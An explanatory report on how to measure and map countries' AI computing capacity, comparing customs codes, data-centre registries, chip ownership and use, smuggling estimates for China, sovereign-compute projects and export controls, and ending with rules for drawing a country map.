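A total based on trade records can include chips that are waiting in a warehouse or have stopped working. It also can't show who uses the chips or where they are within a country. Even the importing country's government may not know this. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities lacked proper records on chip customers in the country.

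Site estimates and trade estimates are most useful together. If trade records suggest that a country has received 300,000 H100-equivalents, and satellite images account for 100,000, the other 200,000 are in unidentified sites, in storage or abroad. A researcher would then know roughly how much capacity is missing and could look for it at the addresses listed in a registry.

### What customs codes record

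Customs offices classify goods under the Harmonized System, a worldwide list of product codes. A code's first six digits mean the same thing in every country, and each country can add more digits for finer categories. No six-digit code is reserved for AI chips, so researchers have to choose codes that cover many of them.

The World Trade Organization counts about 100 product lines as AI-related, from raw silicon to finished servers. de Soyres and colleagues considered this too broad and used only three.

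| Code | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | processing units | complete Nvidia AI servers |
| 8471.80 | other units of data-processing machines | boards that hold AI chips and link them together |
| 8473.30 | parts and accessories | graphics cards |

All three categories also include goods unrelated to AI. In the Federal Reserve (2026) data behind the note, world imports under these codes were about $24 billion in January 2022. Nvidia's total data-centre revenue was $15 billion in the year from February 2022, or about $1.25 billion a month. Even allowing for other companies' chips and the cost of the servers around them, most of the trade under these codes at that time can't have been in AI hardware.

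In the first half of 2025, the three codes covered more than $272 billion of trade, or about $45 billion a month. If ordinary trade had stayed at its 2022 level, AI hardware would account for a little under half of this trade. This is a rough guess, since sales of ordinary servers also change from year to year, but it suggests that growth in trade under these codes is better evidence of AI hardware than the total.

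A narrower trade code doesn't necessarily help. The United States has a ten-digit code specifically for GPUs, but imports under it are far smaller than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. De Soyres and colleagues think this is probably because most GPUs arrive inside servers or on graphics cards, which have different codes.

Countries also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025, the American and Taiwanese authorities each recorded about $13 billion of trade between them under the three codes combined. The Americans put most of it under 8471.50, the code for complete servers, but the Taiwanese put less under that code than under either of the other two. Adding the three codes together largely solves this problem. Using only one could make a country's imports look several times too small.

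*AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, shows how trade codes can miss AI hardware or include unrelated goods. It counts servers only under code 8471.80 and finds $35 billion of imports worldwide in 2023. This omits the code the United States uses for most of its AI-related imports from Taiwan, so the American share is probably too low. For chips, it uses the general code for processors, which gives $304 billion of imports in 2023. That is more than six times Nvidia's data-centre revenue over roughly the same year, so most of those processors were not for AI.

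Even with a perfect product code, trade records would show the value of shipments in money instead of their computing capacity. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's average prices to show how much AI compute a billion dollars would buy.

| Chip | Approximate price | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (2024) | $12,200 | 0.15 | 12,000 |
| H100 (2024) | $28,200 | 1 | 35,000 |
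| B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | 67,000 |

A billion dollars of B200s has more than five times as much AI compute as a billion dollars of H20s. When China was buying H20s and American companies were buying B200s, import values therefore understated the gap in AI compute between the two countries. Researchers can't correct for this from customs records alone, because the records don't show which chips each country bought. The value of a complete server also includes its processors, memory and casing. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than its GPUs alone.

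### Assembly and re-exports

AI hardware often crosses several borders before it is installed. Mexico's imports under the three codes have grown strongly, and a large part comes from Taiwan, but Mexican factories mostly assemble the parts into equipment for the United States. De Soyres and colleagues find that Mexico's exports of these goods go overwhelmingly to American customers. Ranking countries by gross imports would therefore attribute to Mexico AI compute that ends up in places such as Texas.

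Suppose Taiwan sends $10 billion of boards with AI chips to Mexico, and Mexican factories build them into servers that they sell to the United States for $12 billion. Adding the two countries' imports gives $22 billion, which counts the same chips twice. Subtracting exports from imports removes the double counting but leaves Mexico with minus $2 billion, because the servers are worth more than the boards. Counting chips instead of dollars would correctly give Mexico zero, if customs records included the number of chips.

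Hong Kong, similarly, was the world's largest importer of processor chips in 2023 by the OEC's measure, but it is a trading hub that re-exports many goods. Researchers can subtract exports of the same goods where a country records them. This is difficult when chips arrive under one customs code and leave under another, as they can when a factory builds boards into servers. Shipments that customs offices don't record add further error.

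Quarterly imports can also be a misleading guide to changes in the number of working chips. World imports under the three codes jumped in the first quarter of 2025, partly because companies brought purchases forward. China's imports then fell in the second quarter, amid political tensions and export restrictions. The number of working chips in a country need not have risen or fallen by a similar amount in those months, because companies need time to install new chips and the old ones keep running. Cumulative figures, such as Epoch AI's shares since 2022, are less sensitive to these swings than figures for one quarter.

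## How country rankings change with the measure, and who controls the chips

The table below compares eight countries on four measures. The listings are Mitchell's PeeringDB totals, and the power figures come from the inventory in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. The cloud column comes from the 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, and the last column from Epoch AI's import data. South Africa represents Africa because it was the only country there where the 2025 cloud census found AI chips.

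| | Registered sites, July 2026 | AI-oriented power by 2030, including plans | Best cloud chips, October 2023 | Share of AI compute since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,380 | 35.3 GW | training (H100) | 72% |
| China (mainland) | fewer than about 70 | 2.5 GW | training (A100) | about 10% |
| Brazil | 348 | unknown, at most 1.4 GW | inference (V100) | unknown |
| Germany | 330 | unknown, at most 1.4 GW | training (A100) | unknown |
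| United Kingdom | 248 | 1.4 GW | training (A100) | unknown |
| India | 245 | unknown, at most 1.4 GW | training (A100) | unknown |
| Saudi Arabia | 22 | unknown, at most 1.4 GW | unknown | unknown |
| South Africa | 28 or more | unknown, at most 1.4 GW | inference (V100) | unknown |

The power inventory gives 2030 figures only for the three largest hosts. The United Kingdom is third with 1.4 gigawatts, so none of the other five countries can have more than that in the inventory, though they may have sites that the researchers didn't identify. In the last column, all countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of AI compute, so at most one of them can have more than 9%.

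The South African entry is a minimum because Mitchell gives the number 28 in a sentence about growth, so it could be either the country's total or the number of listings added since 2020.

### China

PeeringDB lists fewer data centres in mainland China than in Hong Kong, yet China almost certainly has more AI compute than any country except the United States. A third country would need more than half of the 18% of AI compute outside the two leaders to overtake China. Euronews (2026) called it striking that Germany and the United Kingdom rank ahead of China in Cloudscene's count. Poor coverage of China is the most likely reason for this ranking, because the size of the American lead varies greatly between sources.

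The research firm Rystad Energy estimates that the United States had 42% of the world's installed data-centre capacity in 2025, twice mainland China's share (Axios, 2026). The next table lists this estimate alongside measures from earlier sections.

| Measure | American total ÷ Chinese total |
|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, 2025 | 1.2 |
| Installed data-centre capacity, 2025 (Rystad) | 2 |
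| Colocation sites, 2025 (TeleGeography) | 2.4 |
| Data-centre electricity use (IDCA) | 3.4 |
| Colocation capacity, 2025 (TeleGeography) | 5.6 |
| AI compute since 2022 (Epoch AI) | about 7 |
| Cloudscene listings | 12 |
| AI-oriented power by 2030, including plans | 14 |
| PeeringDB listings | about 20 or more |

Cloudscene and TeleGeography both mainly cover colocation sites, but the American lead over China is 12-fold in Cloudscene and 2.4-fold in TeleGeography. Real differences in the number of buildings can't explain that gap, so at least one of the two sources covers the countries very unevenly. The inventory of AI-oriented sites has a related weakness because it depends on public evidence about each site. Chip figures depend much less on what Chinese operators publish about their buildings, so the sevenfold American lead in chips is probably the best of these estimates for AI compute.

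That lead is larger than the lead in general data-centre capacity partly because China has weaker chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the import data, gives China 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their computing power, which would make the average AI chip in China about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. The report also gives the United States 78% of the AI compute acquired in the first half of 2026, so the gap is growing. It wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, but its figures for AI compute since 2022 match Epoch AI's own.

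Smuggling makes the Chinese total especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute.

Some of this traffic may be visible in customs records. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the difference consisted entirely of H100 servers at about $39,000 per chip, it would amount to roughly 80,000 chips. A researcher would place those chips in China using China's import records, but in Malaysia using Malaysia's export records.

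### Brazil

Brazil ranks second in PeeringDB but 11th in Cloudscene and Data Center Map. Its PeeringDB rank is much higher than the evidence about chips suggests, probably because Brazil has a tradition of open peering, which adds listings without adding accelerators.

Brazil has slightly more PeeringDB listings than Germany, but the 2023 cloud census found only V100s in Brazil. The country's supercomputers also give no sign of a large hidden stock of accelerators. Brazil had nine of the 500 machines on the June 2025 Top500 list and Germany had 41, according to the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of the *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*.

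A single project could change Brazil's position. ORF Middle East describes a planned campus, Scala AI City, that would start with 54 megawatts and grow to 1.8 gigawatts by 2033. At full size it would have more power than all the AI-oriented sites the inventory expects in the United Kingdom by 2030 combined. A registry that treated the campus as one facility would add only one to Brazil's total of 348.

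### Dates and definitions

The columns in the first table cover different periods. The listings date from July 2026 and the cloud-chip data from October 2023. The chip shares are cumulative, while the power figures are projections to 2030.

The choice of year matters most for the United Kingdom. *AI climate trajectories* projects that the country's AI-oriented sites will use 8.1 terawatt-hours in 2030, 28 times as much as in 2024. This implies about 0.3 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 0.5% of the world total. The country's third place therefore depends almost entirely on campuses that companies have yet to build or fill. The United States, by contrast, was already far ahead in 2024.

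The cloud column has the oldest data, and the 2025 census showed that some countries had moved up since then. The column lists only each country's best chip, so it can't rank Germany, India and the United Kingdom against one another.

Composite rankings can hide such differences in a single score. *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (Combs, 2025) reports on a ranking by the Texan company TRG Datacenters that placed the United Arab Emirates second and Saudi Arabia third, both ahead of China. The score combined supercomputing power with companies' AI activity and governments' readiness for AI, so it doesn't measure AI compute alone.

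TRG ranks both Gulf states above China, but they can't both have more AI compute than China if Epoch AI's figures are right. Epoch AI puts China's share at 10%, and all countries other than China and the United States together have only 18%. TRG also credited the Emirates with more than 188,000 AI chips and about 6,400 megawatts of power. If the chips were H100s, they would need only about 270 megawatts, at 1.45 kilowatts each. The power figure probably includes planned campuses.

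### Where the measures agree

The United States comes first for listings, AI-oriented power and share of AI compute. This agreement is more convincing because the sources behind these columns have mostly separate weaknesses. For example, a building missing from PeeringDB has no effect on a customs record. Only counts of cloud regions with AI chips put anyone else first, with China leading in 2023 and the European Union as a bloc in 2025. Those counts don't measure how many chips each region has.

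Africa has very little capacity by all of these measures. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 1% of the world's colocation capacity and none of the Top500 supercomputers, according to the World Bank. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* gives two totals for the continent, about 256 data centres and just over 140, from different sources. Even the higher total is less than half the 540 it gives for the United Kingdom.

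The evidence is too thin to rank the countries in between reliably. Germany, India and the United Kingdom each have a few hundred listings and some training chips, and any of them could have the most AI compute of the three today.

### Location, ownership and use

Each column of the first table assigns data centres or chips to the country where they are located. "A country's compute" could also mean the chips its companies own, wherever they are, or the chips its people can use.

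Suppose data centres in country J contain 100,000 H100s. Local companies own and use 20,000 of them. An American cloud company owns the other 80,000, renting 10,000 to local customers and 70,000 to foreign ones. People in country J also rent 15,000 H100s in data centres abroad.

| Meaning | Calculation | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on its soil | 20,000 + 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips its companies own | 20,000 | 20,000 |
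| Chips its people use | 20,000 + 10,000 + 15,000 | 45,000 |

An official planning the electricity grid needs the first figure. The second matters to a government that wants to know how much computing capacity it could still control if foreign companies withdrew, and a local start-up cares most about the third.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes how the group divides its estimate of total chip sales among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' figures and its own research on large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had a quarter of the total, equivalent to about five million H100s, mostly in TPUs.

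The five companies' 71% is almost the same as the American share by location, 72%, but the two figures cover different chips. Some of the companies' chips are in their data centres abroad, and other owners, such as SpaceX, have many chips in the United States.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, about half of China's share by location. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which could explain much of the gap. If Google's five million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's total, the total is about 20 million and Chinese companies own about one million. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips would raise China's share to between about 7% and 13%.

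Ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. Most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that cloud partners own nearly all the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic. The ownership figures for China also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Trade in cloud services partly indicates how much computing people use across borders. The World Bank estimates from companies' annual reports that the United States provided 87% of the world's exports of cloud computing and data storage from 2016 to 2021. China's share rose from 1% to 6% in those years, and Germany's fell from 10% to 6%.

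High-income countries bought about 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, upper-middle-income countries bought 14%, and low-income countries bought practically none. Brazil and Mexico together bought a third of the exports that went to developing countries, so Brazilians may have access to considerably more computing than the chips in Brazil provide.

The 87% is only a rough guide to AI, because it covers every kind of cloud service and the data end before ChatGPT's release. Official trade statistics are more recent but far less complete. They record $8.3 billion of American cloud exports in 2023, 4% of the three largest providers' revenue. The World Bank explains that statistical agencies have no standard definition of cloud services, companies often bundle them with other products, and sales between a company and its foreign subsidiaries may not appear in full. If a German firm rents GPUs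 in Frankfurt from an American company's local subsidiary, the statistics may show no American export.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, studied 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to find out how many have foreign operators. They searched 193 countries during 2024 and found projects in 123. The projects include supercomputers and cloud services as well as ordinary data centres, and some were only planned. Reported investment in the projects totals $360 billion.

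The researchers asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects". They read the news articles, government announcements and industry reports it found, and entered nothing directly from its summaries. If Perplexity found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

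| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic companies in other countries | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | close to 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half by investment value, so their projects are much larger than average. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operate 27% by number and 56% by value.

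The biggest weakness is that the operator is unknown for 36% of investment, partly because planned projects often haven't announced one. The American share would stay at 48% if none of those projects had an American operator, and rise to 84% if they all did. Among projects whose operator is known, it is about 75%.

Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. The number of chips a given sum buys depends on construction wages, import costs and bulk discounts. The researchers also found no investment figure for many projects. They expect their estimate of Chinese companies' share to be too low because China publishes little about its projects. The wording of the search may have favoured projects that governments promote as sovereign over ordinary commercial data centres.

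The term "operator" also covers different kinds of control. The researchers treated both AWS and Equinix as operators by default, then checked each case. AWS usually owns the servers it rents out, but Equinix often runs only the building, while its customers own the machines.

The paper also overstates the foreign share. It reports that foreign companies operate about 53% by value, which is the American 48% plus the Chinese 5%. But most of the Chinese 5% is in China, where those companies are domestic. Only about 1% belongs to Chinese companies operating abroad, so the foreign share should be about 49%.

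From their results, Richardson and colleagues estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the American government could claim some authority over. They start with the 54% inside the United States, then add 48% of the remainder:

54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

The 54% comes from Synergy Research Group's figures for hyperscale data centres, which run many things besides AI. Replacing it with Epoch AI's 72% for AI compute gives 85%. That is probably too high, because it assumes American companies operate 48% of the capacity in China. If they operate none there, and 48% of the 18% in other countries, the result is 81%. These are estimates of where American law might apply, not of the power to enforce it.

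### Whose rules apply

Hosting AI compute could give a state regulatory power because, under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens within its borders. Developers need accelerators to train and run large models, and accelerators need buildings, permits and electricity. The host state can inspect those buildings, shut them down if necessary, and require operators to keep records. A country with enough training chips could therefore set conditions on how companies develop models, while one with only inference chips would have more influence over how companies use them.

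Richardson and colleagues cite India and the European Union as examples of governments that link domestic data centres to sovereignty. But when a foreign company owns a data centre, the company's home government can also claim authority over it, because the nationality principle allows a state to regulate its own companies' conduct abroad. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. An American company with a data centre in Brazil could therefore receive conflicting orders from the American and Brazilian governments.

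This limits the host's authority but doesn't remove it. The US government could order the company to stop serving a customer, and Brazil could cut off the electricity or send the police. Richardson and colleagues expect the outcome of such a conflict to depend on each government's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the two states. A law on access to data doesn't necessarily give a government the power to stop a training run.

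Customers' freedom to leave may be a bigger problem for a country that hosts few chips. Training rarely has to happen near users, so a developer that dislikes one country's rules can often rent chips in another. A few hundred chips would give a country very little leverage, even if a local company owned all of them.

States can also agree to separate legal control from location. In 2017, Estonia opened a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where it owns servers that back up its government services. The World Bank reports that Luxembourg gave the site the same rights as an ordinary embassy. A map by location would assign these servers to Luxembourg, although Estonia has legal control over the data on them.

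The United States also has influence through chip design. Every AI project for which the 775-project dataset has GPU information used American designs. American export controls can therefore reach data centres that have no American owner or operator.

According to Epoch AI, those controls still generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips in other countries in April 2026, subject to checks on the customer and the intended use. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

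The rule could change who uses a data centre without moving any chips. Suppose a site in Malaysia loses its Chinese customers and rents the same chips to Indonesian companies instead. The totals by location and by ownership stay the same, but China's total by use falls. Maps of chip locations from before and after the rule would not show this change.

### Rules for drawing a country map

A map of AI compute should state whether it shows location, ownership or use. For a map by location, the evidence supports five working rules:

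1. Use registries to find candidate sites, not to rank countries. Combine several registries, merge duplicate entries, and search separately for private campuses, which most registries omit.

2. Weight each site by its IT power. A 300-megawatt campus should count 150 times as much as a 2-megawatt data centre. Keep planned capacity separate, because many projects run into trouble. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12% of projects overall and 30% of those in Malaysia.

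3. Add evidence about chips, since power alone can't distinguish AI from other computing. A cloud provider's list shows that a region has a certain chip, while satellite images, permits and trade records can help estimate how many there are.

4. Show a range and a date for each country. For China, 5% to 13% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would be more honest than a single figure. The low end counts only the chips that Chinese companies own legally, and the high end adds the top of the range for smuggled ones. Where researchers have found only some of a country's chips, mark the total as a minimum, as the Federal Reserve did for China's clusters.

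5. Never draw "no record" as zero. In August 2026 Epoch AI's map of AI data centres covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. A map that turned its gaps into zeros would show no AI compute in Brazil or South Africa, although cloud companies already rented out V100s in both countries in 2023. Give one colour to countries that have AI chips in unknown numbers, and another to countries where nobody has found any evidence.
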